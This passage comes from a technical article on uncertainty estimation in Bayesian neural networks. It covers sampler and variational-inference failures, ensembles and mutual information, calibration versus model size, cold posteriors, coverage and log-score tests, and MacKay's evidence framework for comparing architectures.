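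Another possible cause is the prior on the noise, a half-normal distribution with parameter 0.001, while the noise in the data has parameter 0.25. If both numbers are standard deviations, combining the prior with 500 residuals gives an estimated noise level of about 0.07. Any inference method would then fit the noise too closely and give intervals several times too narrow. If both are variances, the estimated standard deviation is 0.43 and the true value is 0.5, so the effect is small. MFVI had the same prior, but it tends to overstate the variance near the data, which could have offset the error.

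Coverage beyond the training range is an even weaker test of the sampler. A ReLU network continues roughly in a straight line there, but the true function keeps oscillating, so even a perfect sample from the posterior could miss it.

Computing the limiting GP would distinguish between these explanations. With 500 points this takes about a second, and the noise level can be taken from the chain. If HMC's standard deviations fall below the GP's as the network widens and stay there, the sampler is failing. If they approach the GP's and both methods miss the true values, the problem is the prior. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion from Sheinkman and Wade. In its experiments, sampling gave the most reliable uncertainty, and MFVI was more sensitive to the architecture and the activation function. Neither ranking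 holds for every model and run length.

### Choosing a method in practice

When the data set is small enough for the GP, HMC is worth its computation only if a finite network predicts better than the GP. HMC is safest with one or two hidden layers, since convergence is hard to establish in deeper networks. Several chains from different starting points should agree on the function's mean and standard deviation at a fixed set of inputs, including some in gaps in the training data. If doubling the length of the run noticeably changes the standard deviations, the chain was too short. These checks should come before the comparison of widths from the earlier section, because otherwise a sampling failure will look like an effect of width.

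MFVI is practical for networks too large for HMC. Even at 20 units, one HMC fit took Sheinkman and Wade as long as 35 MFVI fits. Two or more hidden layers are better than one, because the theorem rules out uncertainty in gaps in the data for a single layer. ReLU is safer than tanh or sigmoid in wide networks. If the training error rises as the network widens, the approximation is returning to the prior and the extra units are harmful.

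A gap test detects the other failure. One removes all training points from a strip in the middle of the data, refits, and compares the function's standard deviation inside the strip with its standard deviation at the remaining points. The GP, fitted to a random subset of perhaps 2,000 of the remaining points, shows how much wider the error bars should be in the strip. If the MFVI error bars don't widen in a strip where the GP's widen several-fold, changing the network's width won't help, and a different method is needed to compute them. Ensembles of separately trained networks, the subject of the next section, are the most common substitute.

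Foong and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Monte Carlo dropout's predictions don't change when every data point is duplicated, if the dropout rate and weight penalty stay fixed. In the linear case, its uncertainty doesn't shrink as data accumulate. One can check for this problem by refitting on half the data. The error bars near the data should then be wider, by about 40 per cent if the function variance falls as 1/n.

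## What happens to classifiers and ensembles as they grow

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture, each trained by ordinary gradient descent from a different random starting point. The ensemble predicts the average of their class probabilities, and the disagreement between them measures epistemic uncertainty. Ensembles are the usual substitute for a BNN on image data. In several experiments the members disagreed less as the networks widened, contrary to the common claim about extra units. The calibration of their probabilities is separate from this disagreement and depends more on training than on size.

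### Mutual information

A classifier's uncertainty about a label can be measured by entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over the class probabilities p. Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1, and it is largest, at log C, when all C classes are equally probable. For a set of models, epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

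I = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

This difference is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model. It measures how much, on average, one would learn about the label from being told which model is right. The table gives it for two models and two classes, using natural logarithms.

| Model A, probability of class 1 | Model B, probability of class 1 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
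|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.468 | 0.032 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

When two models both predict 50:50, the label is very uncertain, but their predictions are the same, so all of that uncertainty is aleatoric.

Mutual information can behave differently from function variance. Suppose a network has one output f and gives class 1 the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). Two networks with outputs −2.5 and 2.5 have a mutual information of 0.42. If the outputs are 5 and 10, the function variance is the same but the mutual information is 0.002, because both networks give class 1 a probability above 0.99. Anything that makes the outputs larger, such as longer training, can therefore reduce mutual information without bringing the functions closer together.

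### Disagreement falls as networks widen

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, measured mutual information across many network widths and training set sizes. They used ensembles of 10 networks with two hidden layers, and Monte Carlo dropout with 30 random passes per image. They expected mutual information to fall with more data and rise with more parameters, since a larger model can fit the same data in more ways.

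On MNIST, mutual information fell with more data, as expected, but for both methods it also fell as the hidden layers widened. On CIFAR-10, it was highest along a diagonal where width and training set size increased together, and low for wide networks trained on few images, where a peak had been expected. Wider networks were still generally more accurate at a given training set size.

Uncertainty probably does not keep rising with the number of parameters, because under a scaled prior the exact posterior converges as a network widens. Lower disagreement on MNIST test images may also be justified, because the wider networks classify them better.

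The results on unfamiliar images are harder to justify. Fellaji and Pennerath tested the MNIST networks on pictures of clothing and the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers. They measured the probability that a random unfamiliar image has higher mutual information than a random ordinary test image. Guessing gives 0.5. On MNIST, the unfamiliar images had higher mutual information at every size, though for ensembles the gap shrank with width. On CIFAR-10, mutual information separated the two kinds of image well for wide networks with plenty of data, but the probability fell below 0.5 for wide networks with little data and for narrow networks with a lot of data. The narrow networks may suffer from the variance starvation described earlier.

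Fellaji and Pennerath did not establish the cause. For the small training sets, it may be the length of training. They trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, 200 on CIFAR-10, so a small training set probably meant far fewer gradient steps. Networks whose weights have barely changed from their starting values may all give every class a probability near 0.1, and so agree. This could also explain why the mutual information of their ensemble of 10 larger convolutional networks rose with the number of images up to about a thousand and then fell.

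The problem also affects graph networks, which make predictions about connected items. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that independently trained graph networks converge to very similar functions. When the inputs shifted and errors grew, an ensemble improved the log score by less than 3 per cent.

### Whether a wide network is already an ensemble

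Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposed an explanation that starts from an exactly solvable case, in which several ensembles each average the predictions of M networks. The average of M independent draws has 1/M of the variance of one draw, so with 64 networks in each ensemble, the standard deviation between ensembles is an eighth of that between single networks. As M grows, the ensembles' predictions converge and the mutual information between them goes to zero. The networks inside each ensemble still disagree, but this uncertainty can't be seen by comparing the ensembles' averages.

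Kirsch hypothesizes that the many units of a wide network act like members of an ensemble, so an ensemble of wide networks would be an ensemble of ensembles. He repeated the MNIST experiment and again found that mutual information fell with width, on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed about the same. However, detection of unfamiliar images improved slightly. Detection depends only on how the score ranks the images, so mutual information can shrink everywhere and still be useful, as long as nobody relies on a fixed threshold.

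Kirsch then tried to recover the hidden disagreement. He extracted 10 smaller networks from the widest network he had trained on MNIST, choosing subsets of its weights that differed as much as possible while still fitting the training data. The smaller networks' mutual information nearly matched that of a separately trained ensemble. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search was designed to find subnetworks that differ and would probably find some in any network with spare weights. The extracted ensemble was also worse than the original wide network at using entropy to detect unfamiliar images. Kirsch says the results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't prove it.

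The scaling behind the Gaussian process limit is a reason to doubt the hypothesis, because it keeps the output variance the same at every width. The variance would shrink as 1/H only if the network divided the sum over its H units by H instead of √H. Average pooling, which many image networks use to combine results from different parts of a picture, does divide by the number of terms, so the hypothesis is more plausible there.

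### What an ensemble of infinitely wide networks computes

Kirsch also argued that infinitely wide networks converge to the same function whatever their starting point. A theorem from 2019, which Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) restate in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, shows otherwise for training on squared error. It uses the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′), which measures how much a small gradient step on an example at x′ changes the output at x. In an infinitely wide network with suitable scaling, this kernel is the same for every random start and stays constant during training. A network that computes f₀ before training ends up computing

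f(x) = f₀(x) + wᵀ(y − f₀(X)),  w = Θ⁻¹Θ*

Here X is the set of training inputs, Θ is the matrix of kernel values between them, and Θ* is the vector of kernel values between them and x. All the members have the same w and y and differ only in f₀, which is a draw from the NNGP. The variance between members is therefore the variance of f₀(x) − wᵀf₀(X), which is generally not zero. The members would be identical if every network's output were zero for all inputs before training.

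With noise-free data, the ensemble's variance is at least as large as the exact Bayesian variance at every input. The ensemble's variance is the mean squared error of predicting the untrained function's value f₀(x) with wᵀf₀(X), a weighted sum of its values at the training inputs. The NNGP's posterior variance is the same error with the weights that minimize it, K⁻¹k*. If gradient descent changes only the output weights, Θ equals K and the two variances are equal.

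The earlier example with observations at −1 and 1 shows the size of the difference. For its ReLU network,

Θ(x, x′) = k(x, x′) + x̃·x̃′ (π − θ)/(2π)

where (π − θ)/(2π) is the probability that a unit is on at both inputs. The table gives the function variances without observation noise.

| Input x | Infinitely wide ensemble | Exact posterior (NNGP) | GP posterior with kernel Θ |
|---|---|---|---|
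| 0 | 0.068 | 0.067 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 10 |

In this example the ensemble is almost as good as exact inference. It does worse with noisy data, because members trained to zero error all pass through the same noisy observations. Their variance there is zero, while the exact function variance in the noisy version of the example was 0.0099.

Zanger and colleagues point out that the trained ensemble is not a Bayesian posterior for any prior in the usual form, because its covariance mixes two different kernels, K and Θ. Adding a suitable random function to each network can raise the variance of the starting functions to match Θ, which makes the ensemble a posterior. This posterior, shown in the last column, is four times as uncertain as the NNGP at x = 0. It is exact for a GP with kernel Θ, but that GP is not the limit of a BNN with the same weight distribution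 as its prior.

Random network distillation takes less compute than an ensemble. It trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on the training inputs. The copy is accurate near those inputs and poor elsewhere. At infinite width, half the expected squared copying error equals the ensemble's variance, and a copying network with K outputs gives the same distribution of variance estimates as an ensemble of K + 1 networks. In a small experiment with 10 training points, the two methods agreed more closely as the networks widened.

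Work in physics provides evidence that real ensembles resemble infinite-width ones. In *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025) trained 150 networks at each training set size. The networks had only 30 erf units in each hidden layer and were trained with squared-error loss on MNIST, CIFAR and a task of estimating a particle's energy. The spread of the test loss across networks, as a fraction of its mean, had the same order of magnitude as the infinite-width prediction, and both became nearly independent of the number of training examples. However, the spread of the loss is only an indirect measure of disagreement at individual inputs.

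Two differences from the theorem probably help explain why mutual information falls with width in the image experiments. First, image classifiers normally train on log loss, which keeps falling as outputs grow even after every training image is classified correctly, and large outputs hide disagreement, as in the earlier example with outputs of 5 and 10. Second, narrow networks have random kernels that differ between members, and this extra source of disagreement disappears as the networks widen. If this is the cause, mutual information would fall towards a positive limit. Neither Fellaji and Pennerath nor Kirsch compared the ensembles with an exact posterior, so we can't tell from their results whether the wide ensembles have too little uncertainty or the narrow ones too much.

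### Size and calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen class. The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. With predictions sorted into bins by confidence, it is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. A model that is 95 per cent confident on every image and right on 90 per cent of them has an expected calibration error of 0.05, and so does a model that is 85 per cent confident with the same accuracy.

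The belief that large networks are overconfident comes in large part from Guo and co-authors, who found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that wider and deeper image classifiers were more accurate but worse calibrated. They attributed part of this to overfitting of the log loss. During training, the loss on test images began to rise while the number of misclassified images was still falling.

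Accuracy and log loss can rise together. With two classes, a model that is right on 90 per cent of images at 90 per cent confidence has a log loss of 0.325. If further training takes it to 92 per cent accuracy and 99 per cent confidence, the log loss rises to 0.378, because each remaining mistake adds 4.6 to the total loss instead of 2.3. A large network can fit every training image and then reduce the training loss further by increasing its outputs, which makes it more confident on test images too.

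Minderer and co-authors (2021) reached a different conclusion with newer models such as vision transformers, which were more accurate and better calibrated than older ones. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) attributes such differences to when training stops. People who train image classifiers watch the error rate and often continue after the test loss starts to rise, while people who train language models usually stop before that point.

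More recent studies of image models have not found that calibration follows size. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that the latest models were underconfident. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, classified 86.2 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly and had a calibration error of 0.094, mostly from underconfidence. An older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8 per cent and an error of 0.038. Temperature scaling, which divides all the outputs by a constant chosen on held-out data, reduced the errors to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the transformer. When the images were corrupted, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which partly offset the newer models' underconfidence and improved their calibration.

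Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 ImageNet models and found no statistically significant correlation between calibration error and the number of parameters. The amount of training data made a clear difference. Convolutional networks first trained on a larger collection of images had about half the calibration error of networks of the same size trained on the smaller one, at 0.0026 against 0.0048. (These figures combine two measures and are not comparable with Hekler's.)

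These comparisons mix models that differ in many ways besides size. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, came closer to isolating the effect of size. Among networks trained from scratch, calibration tended to get worse as size increased, in line with Guo and co-authors. A vision transformer with large-scale pretraining was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch, so pretraining, rather than size, explains the improvement. Ensembles were better calibrated than their members on both familiar and shifted data, with every correction tested. Averaging doesn't guarantee this. It lowers confidence where the members disagree and usually raises accuracy, so an ensemble of well-calibrated members could be underconfident.

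Results for language models are just as mixed. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), calibration improved with size across the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though the gains levelled off. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the confidence models state in words was high and hardly changed with size. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was closer to that confidence. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images, the larger model had the lower calibration error in 8 of 15 comparisons, about what chance would give.

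### Infinitely wide classifiers

The limiting GP lets researchers study how a classifier would behave if it averaged over the posterior instead of following one training run. In *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020) added a softmax, which turns outputs into class probabilities, to the NNGP. The resulting posterior has no closed form, so they sampled it. They compared it with a single finite network that had the same architecture and the same weight and bias variances, trained by gradient descent. The training data came from CIFAR-10, and the test data included foggy CIFAR-10 images and photographs of house numbers.

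| Test | Fully connected network | Its GP | Convolutional network | Its GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 0.487 | 0.518 | 0.576 | 0.609 |
| CIFAR-10, calibration error | 0.209 | 0.072 | 0.283 | 0.031 |
| Heavy fog, calibration error | 0.279 | 0.057 | 0.420 | 0.134 |
| House numbers, mean confidence | 0.537 | 0.335 | 0.718 | 0.463 |

The GP was better on every measure. Tuning the network's settings separately made it more accurate but left its calibration much the same. The comparison is poor evidence about the effect of width, because the GP is infinitely wide and also averages over functions, while the network is finite and does no averaging. Adlam and colleagues attribute part of the network's poor calibration to the training method. House numbers belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so a model that recognised them as unfamiliar would have a confidence near 0.1, but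 even the GPs' confidence was far higher.

Exact GPs on raw images are much less accurate than modern networks, so Adlam and colleagues also tried a GP on the features of a large pretrained network, treating the class labels as numbers to predict. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its median calibration error was 0.025, compared with 0.160 for ordinary logistic regression on the same features. An ensemble of small networks on those features did little better than logistic regression, at 0.154, probably because its members shared the same frozen features and so made similar predictions. Combining the ensemble with dropout and temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.028. For someone with a good pretrained network and a few thousand labelled images, a GP on the network's features is a practical way to get uncertainty estimates from the infinite-width limit.

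### Cold posteriors

Exact Bayesian classifiers have a problem of their own. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel and colleagues sampled from

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

with different temperatures T. Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1, and a lower temperature concentrates the distribution on the weight settings that fit best. Unlike the tempering in the previous section, this formula applies the power to the prior as well as the likelihood. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, temperatures well below 1 improved accuracy, log loss and calibration error. More samples would not have rescued the ordinary posterior, whose estimated log loss with infinitely many samples was still 0.341, clearly worse than at low temperatures. Researchers call this the cold posterior effect.

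A sampler that explores the weights badly could produce such a result, but Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, also found it in the limiting GP, which has no weights to explore. They trained a GP classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, and temperatures below 1 improved both its accuracy and its log likelihood.

Their explanation is that the usual priors assume far more label noise than these data sets contain. One measure of the assumed noise is the probability, under the model, that two people would disagree when labelling the same image independently. If the outputs for two classes are independent Gaussians of variance c under the prior, and p is the resulting probability of class 1, the probability of disagreement is 2E[p(1 − p)].

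| Prior variance c of each output | Probability that a second label differs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% |

For carefully checked images of handwritten digits, even the last figure is probably too high. With c = 1 and no other relevant data, the model would give only 64 per cent probability to the correct label of a training image. The model is therefore underconfident, and lowering the temperature compensates for this. At c = 1,000, a temperature of 0.01 reduces the chance of disagreement to about 0.4 per cent.

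Without the 1/H scaling, the variance c grows in proportion to the width H, and for large c the probability of disagreement falls as 1/√c. Quadrupling the width then halves the label noise implied by the model. An unscaled classifier can therefore become more confident near its training data as it gets wider.

GP regression shows the same mechanism without any approximation. Changing the temperature T multiplies the predictive variance, including the noise, by T and does not change the mean prediction. Adlam and colleagues generated 100 points with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and made predictions with the correct kernel. T = 1 gave the best log likelihood when they assumed the correct noise level. A lower temperature was best when they assumed a standard deviation of 1, and a higher one was best when they assumed 0.01. In this case a cold posterior corrects for assuming too much noise,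 which one could also do by changing the noise variance directly.

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) attributes the cold posterior effect to underfitting. If the true class probabilities are 0.01 or 0.99 but the model can only produce values between 0.2 and 0.8, the posterior cannot fit the data closely enough. Adding wrong labels weakens the effect by making the data as noisy as the model assumes.

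Label noise does not fully explain the cold posterior effect. Izmailov and colleagues, whose HMC runs came closest to the exact posterior, traced most of the effect in their experiments to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. Other researchers still found the effect after handling augmentation in a properly Bayesian way. The most recent comparison, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026), left augmentation out. It combined four weight priors with several inference methods on MNIST, a set of clothing images and CIFAR-10, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The inference method made a large difference, but the prior made little, even though some priors had much heavier tails than others. MFVI showed a strong cold posterior effect, which fits its tendency to overstate the variance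 near the data. The Laplace approximation, a Gaussian fitted around one trained network, gave varying results.

Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the inference method and tuning the temperature on held-out data before working on the prior. Their search stopped at T = 1, so they would have missed any model that needed a higher temperature, such as one that assumes too little noise. The best temperature may also change with the size of the network. Zhang and Randrianarisoa's result for linear networks implies that MFVI needs a lower temperature as width grows, so comparing widths at one fixed temperature can favour the width that temperature suits best. It is safer to tune the temperature separately at each width, on data not used in the final comparison.

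## Testing the error bars and choosing between architectures

Held-out data can show that a network's error bars are the wrong size, but not whether the model or the inference method is at fault. Coverage and the log score need only one fit and some held-out data, so they come first. The gap and simulation tests require new fits, but they are worth running before changing the architecture, because widening a network does not fix a sampling chain that is too short.

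### Coverage

To measure the coverage of 95 per cent intervals, one takes many posterior samples of the prediction at each held-out input, finds their 2.5 and 97.5 per cent quantiles, and counts how many true values lie between them. Sheinkman and Wade do this for two intervals, one for the function, computed from samples of f(x), and one for a new observation, computed by adding a random draw of the noise to each sample.

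Intervals for the function are easy to confuse with intervals for noisy observations. Suppose a model correctly gives the function a standard deviation of 0.1 and the noise a standard deviation of 0.5. Its 95 per cent interval for the function would contain only about 30 per cent of noisy observations, which looks like severe overconfidence even though the model is right. Testing function intervals requires the true function values, which are usually available only for simulated data.

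If the 95% intervals are correct and the points are independent, the coverage of 100 points has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/100), or about 0.022. Coverage of 80 out of 100 is then about 7 standard errors too low. But the points are often not independent, because a network that is wrong about the function at one input is usually wrong at neighbouring inputs too. If the 100 points fell into 10 independent groups, each entirely inside or entirely outside the intervals, the standard error would be 0.069 and the shortfall only 2.2 standard errors. This dependence matters most for function intervals and for data with little noise. When the noise is much larger than the function's uncertainty, misses are nearly independent.

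Large noise causes a different difficulty, because it can hide errors in the function variance. In the first section's example with noise variance 1, an algorithm gave a function variance of 0.01 where the correct value was 0.10. Its 95 per cent intervals would cover 94 per cent of observations but only 46 per cent of true function values. Detecting the one-point shortfall in coverage of observations at two standard errors would take about 1,800 independent observations.

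Errors can also cancel in the overall coverage. If 80 test points lie near the training data and are all covered, and 20 lie in sparse regions with 75 per cent coverage, the overall coverage is 95 per cent. Grouping the test points by distance to the nearest training input would reveal this.

It helps to check coverage at several interval levels. Sheinkman (2025), in *Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, plots coverage against the stated level. Correct intervals fall on the diagonal, intervals that are too wide fall above it, and intervals that are too narrow fall below it. If the errors are Gaussian with twice the stated standard deviation, the 50 per cent interval covers 26 per cent of them and the 95 per cent interval covers 67 per cent.

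### The log score

Coverage does not measure whether the intervals are narrow enough to be useful. A model that ignores the inputs and always predicts the overall mean and spread of the data can have perfect coverage. The log score favors narrow intervals as long as they are calibrated. It is a proper scoring rule because the true distribution has the best expected score.

For a Gaussian prediction with standard deviation σ and error e, the negative log score, or cost, is

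½ log 2π + log σ + e²/(2σ²)

If the errors really have a spread of 1, the average costs are:

| Stated spread | Average cost | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.23 | 67% |
| 1 | 1.42 | 95% |
| 2 | 1.74 | 99.99% |

Halving the spread worsens the log score by 0.81 and doubling it worsens the score by 0.32, so the log score penalizes overconfidence more than the same degree of underconfidence. Because the score includes a squared term, a single large error can also dominate the average. One error of 10 stated standard deviations among 100 points worsens the average by 0.5, so it helps to list the points with the worst scores before comparing models.

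An accurate mean can make up for error bars that are too narrow when models are compared by log score. A network whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.7, but whose predicted standard deviation is 0.5, has an average negative log-likelihood of 1.21. This is better than the score of the correctly calibrated model in the table, although the network's 95 per cent intervals cover only 84 per cent of outcomes. Sheinkman and Wade left test log-likelihood out of their main comparison, noting that a higher value need not mean a better approximation to the posterior or a smaller prediction error. Checking coverage alongside the log score avoids most of this confusion.

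When there are too few data for a separate test set, one can estimate the score by leaving out one observation at a time. This doesn't require n refits, because posterior samples from a single fit can be reweighted by 1/p(yᵢ | w) to remove the influence of observation i. A few samples may then have enormous weights, so Sheinkman and Wade use a method that smooths the largest weights and gives a warning when the result is unreliable. Some of their networks triggered the warning, but a second estimate of the score agreed with the first. Within each inference method, networks with better leave-one-out scores also had smaller errors, even outside the training range. HMC and MFVI gave scores on different scales, so Sheinkman and Wade did not use the scores to compare the two methods.

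### A gap in the data

The previous sections removed the training points from a strip to see whether the error bars widen there. The removed observations can also be used to score the model's predictions in the strip. Random held-out points are mostly surrounded by training points, so good coverage on them is weak evidence about predictions further away.

The strip must be wide enough for the exact error bars to widen noticeably inside it, because otherwise a good method and a bad one look alike. For a GP with kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), prior standard deviation 1 and one noise-free observation at each edge of the strip, the standard deviation in the middle is 0.17 if the strip is 1 unit wide, 0.59 at 2 units and 0.98 at 4. More observations outside the strip would reduce these figures.

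The observations in one strip share nearly the same function error, so if they all lie outside the interval, that is close to a single miss. Correct 95 per cent intervals miss one strip in 20. Removing several strips in turn and refitting each time gives a more reliable result. With many inputs, one can remove a cluster of neighbouring points instead.

Rasmussen and Ghahramani, in *Occam's Razor*, give an example of the failure this test is meant to catch. They fitted sums of sines and cosines to 24 noisy observations of a step function, with one group of 16 points and one of 8. A model with six frequencies predicted with high confidence a dip between the groups, where the true function is flat. It was also the most probable of the 12 sizes they compared, so a good fit and a high model probability did not protect against a false prediction in the gap.

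### Simulated data with a known answer

The exact error bar is unknown for real data, but for data drawn from a GP, the formulas for the posterior mean and variance give it. To test a network, one draws function values from its limiting GP at the real training inputs and some test inputs, adds noise at the training inputs, and fits the network to the noisy values. The network is overconfident at test inputs where the ratio of its standard deviation to the GP's is below one. The earlier example with two observations is a quick first test, since a very wide ReLU network should reproduce the variance of 0.070 at the midpoint.

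A narrow network can fail this test even with perfect inference, because its exact posterior differs from the GP's. Another simulation avoids this problem by using the network's own prior. One draws weights w₀ from the prior, adds noise to that network's outputs, and fits a network of the same architecture to them. Given the data, w₀ is distributed exactly as a draw from the posterior. If one ranks the true value f(x; w₀) at a test input among the values from 99 independent posterior samples, every rank from 1 to 100 is therefore equally probable.

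Repeating this for 100 simulated data sets, with one test input in each, gives 100 independent results, so the standard error of 0.022 applies without adjustment. The error bars are too narrow if the ranks pile up at both ends, and too wide if they pile up in the middle. This test works at any width or depth, but a hundred fits may be practical only for small networks or for MFVI.

### Changing one thing at a time

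Comparing the own-prior simulation with real data narrows down the cause.

| Coverage on simulated data | Coverage on real data | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Too low | Inference method first |
| Correct | Too low | Prior, noise model or number of units |
| Too low | Correct | Two errors that cancel |

When repeated simulations take too long, one can approach the same question by changing the sampler length, then the width, then the prior scale, while holding everything else fixed, including the noise variance. If the sampler estimates the noise, the estimate needs recording at each step, because a larger value can make up for missing function variance.

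After the earlier checks on the length and starting points of the chains, held-out error can help show whether the sampler has run long enough. Neal ran a sampler for 4,000 iterations, which took 10 hours, on a network with 17,457 parameters that predicts whether a molecule produces a biological response. He plots held-out error for predictions averaged over 1, 5, 25, 250 and 1,000 iterations, and traces the scales of the weights over the run. When longer averages no longer reduce the error, the mean prediction has probably settled. The error bars may need a longer run, because their ends depend on settings the sampler rarely visits.

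**Width.** Once the sampler is reliable, one doubles the number of units while keeping the 1/H scaling, as in the earlier error-bar test. A large change in the predictions suggests that the network had too few units, especially if the residuals also show a pattern. In that case, more posterior samples would only give a more accurate description of what the University of Edinburgh's *Bayesian complexity control* calls "the least bad fit".

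**Prior scale.** If longer runs and more units leave the error bars unchanged, the prior scale is the next thing to check. It comes last because raising it widens the error bars whatever the original fault was. In the earlier one-observation formula, with prior variance 1, noise variance 0.04 and correlation 0.6, doubling σᵥ raises the function's standard deviation from 0.81 to 1.60 at the unobserved input, but by only 1.5 per cent at the observed input. If a chain gave half the correct spread, doubling σᵥ could therefore produce good coverage away from the data and hide the sampling fault.

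The same calculation shows that poor coverage close to the data is rarely due to σᵥ. The more likely causes are the noise variance and the scale of the input weights, which determines how quickly the function can change between observations.

### MacKay's evidence framework

Bayes' rule can also compare whole architectures. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, used the marginal likelihood p(D | M) for this, which he called the evidence for model M. It is the probability of the data averaged over the prior:

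p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | w, M) p(w | M) dw

If all the models are equally probable beforehand, their posterior probabilities are proportional to their evidence. For two architectures whose log evidence differs by 3, the odds are about 20 to 1.

The average contains a penalty for complexity. MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, explains it for one parameter with a flat prior of width Δ₀ and a posterior peak of width Δ:

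evidence ≈ best-fit likelihood × Δ/Δ₀

The ratio Δ/Δ₀ is called the Occam factor, after the principle that an explanation should be no more complicated than necessary. If the prior has width 10 and the data narrow the parameter to a width of 0.1, the factor is 0.01. Adding this parameter therefore raises the evidence only if it improves the best log-likelihood by more than 4.6. A parameter that the data leave undetermined has Δ close to Δ₀ and adds almost no penalty.

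With k parameters and a roughly Gaussian posterior, the Ockham factor becomes p(w*)(2π)^(k/2)/√det A, where w* is the posterior peak and A is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at w*. Priebe (2019), in *The exact form of the ‘Ockham factor’*, shows that log evidence is exactly a measure of fit minus a measure of flexibility. In Gaussian linear models, the flexibility approaches the Bayesian information criterion's penalty of ½ log n per parameter as the number of data points n grows, but Priebe cautions against substituting that simpler formula.

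The Gaussian approximation to the evidence needs a correction for neural networks. Swapping hidden units, or reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit, leaves the function unchanged. The posterior of a tanh network with H units in one layer therefore has H! × 2^H equivalent peaks, and an approximation around one peak leaves out the others. If the peaks don't overlap, the missing term in the log evidence is 6.0 for 4 units and 16.1 for 8. Leaving it out would bias the comparison towards the smaller network by a factor of about 27,000.

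MacKay also used the evidence to set the weight penalty and the noise variance. The effective number of parameters, γ, is a sum of fractions like the one in the section on narrow networks. At the maximum of the evidence,

s² = (sum of squared residuals)/(n − γ)

With 100 observations and γ = 20, dividing by n instead would understate the noise variance by 20 per cent.

To test the framework, MacKay trained about a hundred networks of varying complexity on one interpolation problem. The evidence correlated very well with test error, though much less well when all the weights shared a single decay rate. The networks that fitted the training data best did not predict best. MacKay considered it an advantage that the method needs no validation set, so all the data can go into fitting. However, he acknowledged that nobody had yet established a theoretical link between evidence and prediction error.

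### When the evidence doesn't depend on size

Neal argued that there is no need to limit a network's size if the prior is suitable. This seems to contradict MacKay's penalty for complexity. In the exchange *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), the statistician Andrew Gelman likewise said he almost always wanted a bigger model than the one he was using.

Rasmussen and Ghahramani showed that the disagreement is mostly about priors. They used sine-and-cosine models with 0 to 11 frequencies. When every coefficient had the same prior variance, the evidence peaked at about six frequencies and then fell, because each extra frequency made the functions under the prior rougher. When the prior variance of the coefficients fell as 1/d³ with frequency d, the evidence levelled off once the model was large enough, and the predictions and error bars stopped changing. These error bars looked more reasonable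 than those of the six-frequency model with equal prior variances.

The evidence still penalised complex functions, but it did not penalise a model just for having more parameters. In a model with 200 frequencies, Rasmussen and Ghahramani varied the exponent that controls how fast the coefficients shrink. The evidence was highest when the exponent was about 3, the value that had given the level curve.

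The 1/H scaling has the same effect in a neural network. Based on the acceptance rates in Hron and colleagues' rejection-sampling experiment, the log evidence rose by 0.96 from 1 unit to 100, but by only 0.03 from 100 to 1,000. The evidence therefore barely helps to choose H for a wide network, but it can still be used to choose the weight variances, the activation function and the depth. The limiting GP gives the evidence in closed form for each candidate.

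People sometimes compare architectures by the ELBO, which MFVI maximizes. The ELBO equals the log evidence minus the KL divergence from the approximation to the exact posterior. If it drops as a network with a scaled prior widens, the cause is probably a worse approximation rather than a worse model.

### Evidence and test error in small networks

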